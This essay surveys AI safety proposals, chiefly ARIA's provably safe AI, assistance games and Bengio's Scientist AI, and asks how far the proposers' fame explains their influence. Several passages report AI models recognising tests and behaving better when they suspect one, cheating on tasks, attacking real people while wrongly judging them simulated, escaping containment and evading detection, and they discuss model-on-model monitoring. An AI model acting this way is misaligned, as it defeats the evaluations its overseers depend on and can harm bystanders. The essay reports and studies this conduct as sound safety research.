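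The machine-learning award would have taken almost a third of the budget. ARIA had already funded the first phase, in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that just before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

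Dalrymple said the reason was that general-purpose AI had improved too fast. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable at release than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, had also exceeded expectations. He concluded that companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund. The rapid progress in theorem proving makes this reason convincing. It also fits the framework, since a proof checker can check a proof regardless of who trained the AI that wrote it.

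He also described how companies might come to use the tools. They want difficult new tasks on which to train their models, and proofs provide a training signal that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases tested. ARIA therefore planned to release its tools free of charge, hoping that companies would train models on them and so make the models better at using them. Companies could do this whatever they think about catastrophic risk, which makes it a more plausible route to adoption than asking them to replace neural networks. But it would only make the models better at proving things, without providing any guarantee about the models themselves.

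ARIA's reason for dropping the next round of applications is more damaging to the original idea. The aim had been to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. An electricity grid operator, for example, would receive a solution with a quantified guarantee but could not send arbitrary requests to the model behind it. This protects the public only if people can't get equally powerful AI without such restrictions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" ("dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes). If anyone can use such a model directly, a safe service for grid operators is still useful, but it no longer keeps the dangerous abilities out of reach.

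Omohundro proposed controlling the hardware to address the same problem, while ARIA chose to strengthen the likely targets. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. About ten years earlier, an American military research project had shown that formally verified software could be meaningfully secure. Its leader, Kathleen Fisher, has since become ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and software gives researchers much quicker feedback than physical infrastructure.

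In its current call for proposals, on a later version of the *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. The teams must state what kinds of attack they considered and what they assumed. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. This is close to the experiment missing from the vericoding results, in which attackers try to do harm while a valid proof still holds. Any successful attack would point to a false assumption or a requirement that nobody had written down. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some quarters.

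The record is too mixed to call a failure. The £59 million is still there, the work on tools has grown, and the first cancellation happened because machines became good at proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted. When Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, ARIA replaced him with Nora Ammann, a co-author and supporter of the framework.

The distinctive claim of Guaranteed Safe AI, that people could model parts of the physical and social world well enough to prove useful things about them, did not survive this adaptation. The cancelled round would have tested that claim outside software. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful groundwork, but it falls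 well short of an AI managing a supply chain under a guarantee. Most of what ARIA now plans to demonstrate is verified software, which even a critic like Zac Hatfield-Dodds already supported. Provably safe AI has so far had partial success in the area where critics had the fewest doubts, and its more ambitious claim remains untested.

### From Berkeley to Google DeepMind

Neither LawZero nor ARIA builds the leading models. Of the three proposals, assistance games are the most likely to have influenced how companies build those models, if any has, because they are the oldest and several people who worked on them with Russell later joined AI companies. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, and Rohin Shah, Russell's former student, both went to Google DeepMind.

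The company's plan for technical AGI safety, published in April 2025, has Shah as its first author and Dragan as its last. It relies on training, in which people supervise models with help from other AI systems, and on monitoring the models and restricting access to them in case the training fails. Its summary mentions uncertainty estimation only as one of several supporting techniques. Shah and Dragan knew assistance games as well as almost anyone and had the chance to put them at the centre of a large company's safety plan, but they chose the programme of the empirical agendas instead.

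In 2023, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that alignment researchers had made little progress while they had only theory to work with. She wrote that many people now saw assistance games as "mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and cited Shah and another researcher, Alex Turner. A commenter checked the links and found that neither supported the claim. Shah then replied that it did not describe his view accurately.

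He separated the question of what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from the question of how to make it do that, which deep learning addresses. Researchers can therefore combine the two, and he had co-written a paper that did. He also thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude behaved much like the assistants the theory describes, and he counted this as a clear success for its predictions. But he thought it unlikely that the work on CIRL, the original name for assistance games, had done much to cause this, so he said the research looked less useful in hindsight. He considered how to make AI do what people want the more pressing question, spent most of his time on it, and described himself as mildly against further work on assistance games. When asked, Turner said he thought assistance games were mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence".

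Shah's judgement deserves a lot of weight because he had worked on the theory, worked at a company that builds chatbots, and had some personal reason to find that his earlier research mattered. It is still one person's estimate, in a forum comment, of something hard to observe. Russell had said that AI needed to stop optimising objectives that people had written down in advance. Developers have since done this by training models on human feedback, and Shah also credited researchers at Russell's centre with a lot of the early work on that method.

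Russell's work may have influenced companies through methods for learning from people's judgements, which members of his centre helped to develop and companies now use widely. The mathematics of the assistance game seems to have had much less effect. Companies in effect accepted Russell's objection to fixed objectives without adopting his explanation of why a machine would let people correct it. Preference training teaches a chatbot to behave helpfully, and the chatbot may ask what a user means. But nothing in the training makes it track how uncertain it is about human goals, or gives it the reason to accept shutdown that the off-switch game provides.

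Dragan co-wrote AssistanceZero, the Minecraft experiment, in the same year as the company's safety plan. So at least some of the people who joined the company stayed interested in assistance games, even though its published plan relies on other methods. Engineers' own accounts of why they designed chatbots as they did would be better evidence of the theory's influence than either fact.

### Why companies have not switched to Scientist AI

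Scientist AI is the proposal closest to what companies already do. They commonly use one leading AI agent to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Bengio's guardrail would do a similar job with a different kind of model. Rob Wiblin pointed out to him that Anthropic had set its Mythos model to monitor itself because other models were less intelligent. Wiblin thought this looked contradictory, since a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust it to monitor itself. Bengio agreed, and compared a dishonest monitor to a prison guard who takes bribes.

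Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double a company's computing costs, because the company would have to train two large models. Bengio accepted the estimate but thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. He chose the guardrail as his first product partly because companies could add it without rebuilding anything.

Wiblin also asked Bengio why companies weren't already investing in Scientist AI if, as Bengio believes, it might be more capable than current models. Bengio replied that he didn't think they really understood what he was doing, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He added that companies have the money to try a different method, but competition is so fierce that their staff concentrate on small improvements to the current one. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind its competitors might be more willing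 to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a likely candidate.

The explanation about attention is believable, but it would excuse the neglect of almost any unfamiliar proposal, good or bad. The explanation about understanding is easier to check, because LawZero published the theorem in July and researchers at the companies can now say whether they accept its assumptions. A company could also understand the argument and still reasonably wait for an experiment, since nobody has tried the method at scale.

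In April, Bengio hoped a successful demonstration would persuade the companies to pay for larger models. By October, he was writing to their researchers that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and inviting them to leave. He wrote that LawZero and others like it lacked "time, and people like you". If governments provide the billions he is seeking, LawZero could train a large model itself and would need the companies less, though someone would still have to persuade the rest of the world to use the model.

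Many safety researchers have another reason to stay where they are, which Wiblin illustrated with deliberately rough numbers. Suppose reckless development creates a 50% chance of disaster, and fixing the worst mistakes would bring it down to 10%. The remaining risk would still be terrible, but replacing the whole approach with something perfectly safe would remove only 10 more percentage points, compared with 40 from the first step. Bengio joked that the second step was infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. Wiblin answered that he was talking about expected value, which is the right measure because what matters is the probability of disaster.

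The argument's weakness is its assumption that the fixes come first and work. If there is instead an even chance that they do nothing, the average remaining risk is 30% (halfway between 10% and 50%), and a proposal that removed all of it would be worth 30 points. If that proposal had a one in ten chance of succeeding, whether or not the fixes worked, it would be worth 3 points on average, compared with 20 for the fixes. On these invented figures, most researchers should still work on the fixes, but the alternative would deserve far more than the handful of people it had in 2025. Bengio similarly argues for trying several approaches at once. He accepts that the companies' methods might work, but says his own would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend.

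So a lot depends on how sure anyone can be that the fixes are working. Researchers check this mainly by testing, and the tests became harder to interpret during 2026.

### When models recognise the test

UK AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, so good results are less reassuring.

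The figure is easy to misread because considering that something might be a test is different from being sure of it, and neither necessarily changes what the model does. In an Anthropic measurement closer to the real concern, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a large minority of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 (43%) reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

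The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour. The company tells its models in writing to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. Readers of its safety report can't easily tell how far Mythos 5.2 follows that instruction.

A small experiment released alongside Claude Fable 5.2 used a task designed to tempt a model into cheating (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding one sentence at the start, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Somebody who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have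 underestimated its cheating on that task almost fivefold.

These findings come from a couple of days' work on a single task, which peralice picked because it seemed the most telling, and the post describes them as very tentative. But another observation in the post supports them. Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time across a larger set of tasks that tempted models to cheat, a third as often as the next best model, yet it exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. Some of its apparent improvement may therefore come from recognising traps.

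Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

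Good test results have therefore become harder to trust, although bad ones remain informative. This and the year's incidents weaken the case for relying on the empirical agendas alone. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio lists agents that broke out of containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. However, researchers found the problem with testing by using the empirical agendas' own methods, including interpretability, and they may find ways to reduce it.

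It also doesn't show that any of the alternatives works. Verification has an advantage here because a proof checker returns the same result whether or not the AI that wrote the proof suspects a test. ARIA's verified software would therefore keep its guarantee with a model like Fable 5.2, provided that the specification was right.

LawZero's planned fine-tuning experiment relies on deception benchmarks. If the model can recognise them, its score could improve without the model becoming more honest. LawZero would have to show that the improvement also holds on tasks the model does not recognise as tests.

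## Whether the proposers' fame made the difference

Governments promised LawZero up to C$300 million before it had published any experiments on Scientist AI, and an unknown researcher probably wouldn't have received the same offer. Yet few researchers outside Bengio's group took up his proposal. Studies of other sciences provide good evidence that fame helps work get read and approved, but much weaker evidence that it persuades other scientists to work on the same ideas.

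### Famous names in peer review

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects peer review by sending reviewers the same finance manuscript under different names. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so their affiliation did not distinguish them. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither.

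| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

These figures come from 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author, so the name could not have affected who agreed to take part. The effect would compound if a paper had to satisfy several people. If two independent reviewers could each block the paper, these rates would give it a 60% chance of getting through under Smith's name and a 12% chance under Inoua's.

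Names also affected who was willing to read the paper. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review it, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than those who learned his name only from the manuscript. Something similar probably happens on forums, where people who open a long post by a stranger are likely to be interested in the subject already.

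Weaker signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found little bias from either. But there is some evidence that names matter in computing. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference at which reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see authors' names. The second result is only a correlation, since conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

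Huber and colleagues used one manuscript and one journal. Smith was famous for closely related work, so reviewers had good reason to expect him to know the subject. The same is true of Bengio when he writes about training neural networks, but much less true of a cosmologist writing about formal verification. Reviewing a paper also takes far less commitment than spending years on somebody else's agenda.

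### A community that argues in public

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose members develop the internet's technical standards, is more like the alignment community. Engineers submit proposals, argue about them on public email lists and revise them. Between 2000 and 2003, overworked staff sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al" when announcing a new proposal. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) compared what happened when this hid the name of a working-group chair, a position roughly like a journal editor's, with what happened when it hid an ordinary author's.

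Hiding a chair's name reduced a proposal's chance of publication more than hiding another author's name did. Simcoe and Waguespack estimated that seeing the names accounted for up to two-thirds of the advantage of having a high-status author, even though anyone could open the proposal and read the full list. People probably relied on names because they had too much to read. The IETF received about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each. When a chair's name was visible, engineers discussed the proposal more and it went through more revisions. Names made no difference for proposals that a working group had effectively commissioned, which got more attention anyway.

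This wasn't necessarily unfair. The chairs' published work was cited more often than other people's within the IETF, and about as often in patents and academic journals. If engineers had been passing weak proposals because of who wrote them, the chairs' work should have been cited less. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names were a useful guide to quality.

Alignment researchers also have far more to read than they can manage, so they probably give an eminent author a hearing that they would not give a stranger. But the IETF chairs had earned their status within the IETF, and alignment researchers may take less notice of status earned outside their field, such as a Turing Award or a bestseller on cosmology. The IETF study is also about getting a document published, which doesn't require anyone else to work on the idea.

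### Changing fields and dominating them

A scientist's eminence in one field may not carry over to another. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the sources they cited in each new piece of work with those they had cited before. On average, the further researchers moved, the less impact the new work had, and this penalty has grown over time. It appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, so seniority doesn't seem to protect against it.

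An outside reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. This matters for Scientist AI because it is less than two years old. A journal-based measure would also miss the large part of the alignment literature that appears on forums. Russell and Bengio did not move very far, because both were still writing about machine learning and probability. Tegmark moved furthest, but by 2023 he had been publishing on machine learning for years. There are too few papers on provably safe AI to tell whether the penalty applied to him.

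Famous scientists can also keep other people out of a subject. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. They compared the subfields these scientists had worked in with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the newcomers had made up for the whole decline. Their output of papers among the most cited 1% rose even more, by about 38%.

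Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to exclude people. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge them.

This reluctance isn't evident in the debate over assistance games, where MIRI, several philosophers and even Russell's own collaborators have published objections. Critics of provably safe AI have been blunter. Critiques of Scientist AI were scarce in 2025, but the proposal's newness is enough to explain that without deference to Bengio. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Most biomedical researchers work in small, specialised groups and rely on one agency for most of their funding, whereas anyone with a good argument about alignment can post it on LessWrong.

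Their result about collaborators may be more relevant. Nearly everyone known to work on Scientist AI works with Bengio, so the agenda would be at great risk if he retired or changed his mind.

### Oracles, tools and predictors before Scientist AI

Another way to judge the effect of fame is by how similar ideas fared when their proposers had no comparable standing in machine learning. Scientist AI has the most predecessors. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that even an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, would be hard to control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that most oracles would have an incentive to manipulate people through their answers. One of their remedies was an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. In 2025, Bengio made the closely related suggestion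 of asking a system for predictions about a world in which it has no influence.

By the time Bengio published his plan, forum readers had seen many like it. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page last updated in December 2024, calls the oracle "a regularly proposed solution".

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related suggestion in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records his view that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does but doesn't try to achieve anything. *Tools versus agents* quotes definitions in which both kinds of AI calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it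 to a person and lists the alternatives. If someone asked how to prevent human suffering, a tool could propose both killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the person could reject the first.

Karnofsky's critics raised nearly every objection that Bengio would later face. Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but is very hard to turn into a precise goal. In one example from the discussion, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which ends the disease at no cost. Another participant pointed to financial trading, where programs that once advised people had gradually taken over most of the trades. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* developed the economic argument that people will prefer agents because agents are more useful.

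Evan Hubinger and colleagues came closest to Bengio's plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on how people could safely use a language model that only predicts. They compare the model's training data to the view from a camera. A user can ask what the camera would show under some condition, but cannot ask directly about the world. For example, the model can predict whether a camera will show a diamond in a vault, but someone may have tampered with the camera. Bengio hopes to overcome this limitation by training the Predictor to distinguish "X" from "someone said X".

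Hubinger and colleagues also worried that a good predictor might imitate a deceptive AI. If a user asked for a brilliant research paper dated ten years from now, the model might predict that an AI would probably be its author, and so produce what that AI would write, including any attempt to deceive its readers. They recommended asking the model to predict the work people would do in a world without advanced AI. Even so, they thought careful use of predictive models was the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of language models.

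Bengio's version has attracted far more money and general press coverage than any of these. Nobody built a laboratory like LawZero around oracles or tool AI. The difference in the number of researchers is much smaller, because so few people were working on Scientist AI in 2025.

Bengio's fame doesn't fully explain the funding. He offered a training method and later a theorem, while the oracle and tool proposals had neither. He also asked at a much better time. In 2012 hardly any government would have considered paying for AI safety research on this scale, whoever proposed it, but by 2026 governments were competing to have their own AI laboratories. Still, his reputation probably at least partly explains Canada's first commitment, which came before the theorem.

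### The forerunners of provable safety and assistance games

George Necula was a doctoral student when he published his paper on proof-carrying code in 1997. He wanted to let a computer safely run a stranger's program, for example a network traffic filter inside an operating system. The program would come with a proof that it obeyed simple rules, such as never touching memory that belongs to other software. Programming language researchers took up the idea widely, even though Necula was not famous.

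Tegmark and Omohundro applied Necula's mechanism to DNA synthesisers, drones and AGI. In both versions the proofs covered only what the rules stated, but this mattered much less for Necula, whose rules were about computer memory. The broader version brought the idea to a new audience and helped lead to the 2024 framework paper. ARIA's programme is harder to attribute to Tegmark's fame, because David Dalrymple designed it and had plans of his own. The verified security software that ARIA now favours is also much closer to Necula's idea than to the 2023 manifesto.

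Assistance games had a less precise forerunner in *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He argued that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Like Russell, he wanted the machine to work out the goal instead of having its designers write it down. Rohin Shah has compared both proposals to poetry about what people want, Yudkowsky's in English and Russell's in mathematics, because neither explains how to build the machine.

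The mathematics made a big difference to other researchers. Yudkowsky's proposal concerned the idealised wishes of all humanity, which nobody could calculate or test. Russell and his students reduced the problem to a game between one person and one machine with a shared payoff. Others could then prove a theorem about the game, find a counterexample or train an assistant to play it. They could have done this just as easily if Russell and his students had been unknown.

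Russell did have a university centre and doctoral students, which Yudkowsky lacked, and his reputation surely helped him get them. Karnofsky's later career shows how this can happen. In 2012 he had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he first assumed the experts had good reasons, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents. He changed his mind partly through getting to know AI researchers and hearing reports from a conference in Puerto Rico organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which became the main initial funder of Russell's centre.

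In Karnofsky's case, prominent scientists seem to have helped most by making concern about AI respectable. He was looking for evidence that experts took the risk seriously, and he could have found it without a view on assistance games. Such influence benefits the whole field, including researchers who work on other agendas.

### Explanations that do not depend on fame

Fame can't explain why some ideas have done much better than others by the same proposer. Russell's centre contributed to methods for learning from human feedback, which companies adopted, while his theory of the off switch stayed in academic papers. Tegmark's benchmark for verified programs runs on any commercial language model, but nobody has built the chips he proposed that would require proofs. In each pair, the more successful idea fitted existing language models.

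A proposal's fit with current models may not be enough, and it can change quickly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* was specifically about language models, but Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether their account would apply once developers trained a model on human feedback. Companies now use much more reinforcement learning, so a proposal that suited the models of 2022 is a worse fit for today's.

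The lack of early experiments is hard to separate from poor fit with existing models, because ideas that fit those models are also easier to test on them. Emergent misalignment was easier to test for this reason, whereas AssistanceZero appeared nine years after the paper that introduced assistance games. LawZero's planned fine-tuning experiment should help separate the two explanations. If it succeeds on an open model and other groups still ignore it, a shortage of experiments was not the main obstacle.

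Many alignment researchers also expect very powerful AI soon, which makes slow projects less attractive. If it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a one-year project has a 90% chance of finishing in time and an eight-year project has a 43% chance. If the annual chance is 20%, those figures fall to 80% and 17%. Shah gave this kind of reason for not working on assistance games, and Dalrymple gave one for moving ARIA's programme towards software.

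This explanation is also incomplete. Bengio expects human-level AI fairly soon and chose a long project anyway. Many people work on reverse-engineering neural networks, although nobody knows how long a full explanation of a large model would take. But they can publish useful partial results along the way, which is harder with an industry standard for chips.

Perhaps forum readers don't care about academic rank. Yudkowsky became one of the most influential people in the alignment community without a university post, and commenters on Bengio's 2025 announcement argued with him as they would with anyone else. The IETF results are a reason for caution, because those engineers also argued in the open and still responded to names. Arb Research's move away from "charisma-based" categories also suggests that personalities had affected how people divided up the field.

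A more plausible version of the argument is that the alignment community has its own celebrities. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were unknown in machine learning but well known to the people who read about oracles, extrapolated volition and tool AI. Comparing their proposals with the later ones therefore compares fame within the community with fame as a scientist, which may count for more with governments than with alignment researchers.

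There are other reasons not to read much into these comparisons. Each later proposal differs from its predecessor in content as well as authorship, and appeared when more people were worried about AI. Three cases are also too few to separate half a dozen explanations, particularly when several of them predict the same thing. Finally, these cases were chosen because they attracted attention. A plan for safe AI that was ignored despite its proposer's eminence would be excellent evidence that fame has limits, but would be easy to overlook.

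Two inexpensive experiments would provide better evidence. A forum could hide authors' names on a random selection of new posts for the first few days. The IETF's staff did something similar, but to save time. A funder could send the same grant application to some reviewers with the applicant's name and to others without it, as Huber and colleagues did with their manuscript. The first experiment would measure how much a name affects the attention a post gets, and the second how much it affects funding. Finding out whether a name also attracts long-term collaborators would take years, and it could not stay hidden because researchers would have to learn it before they joined.
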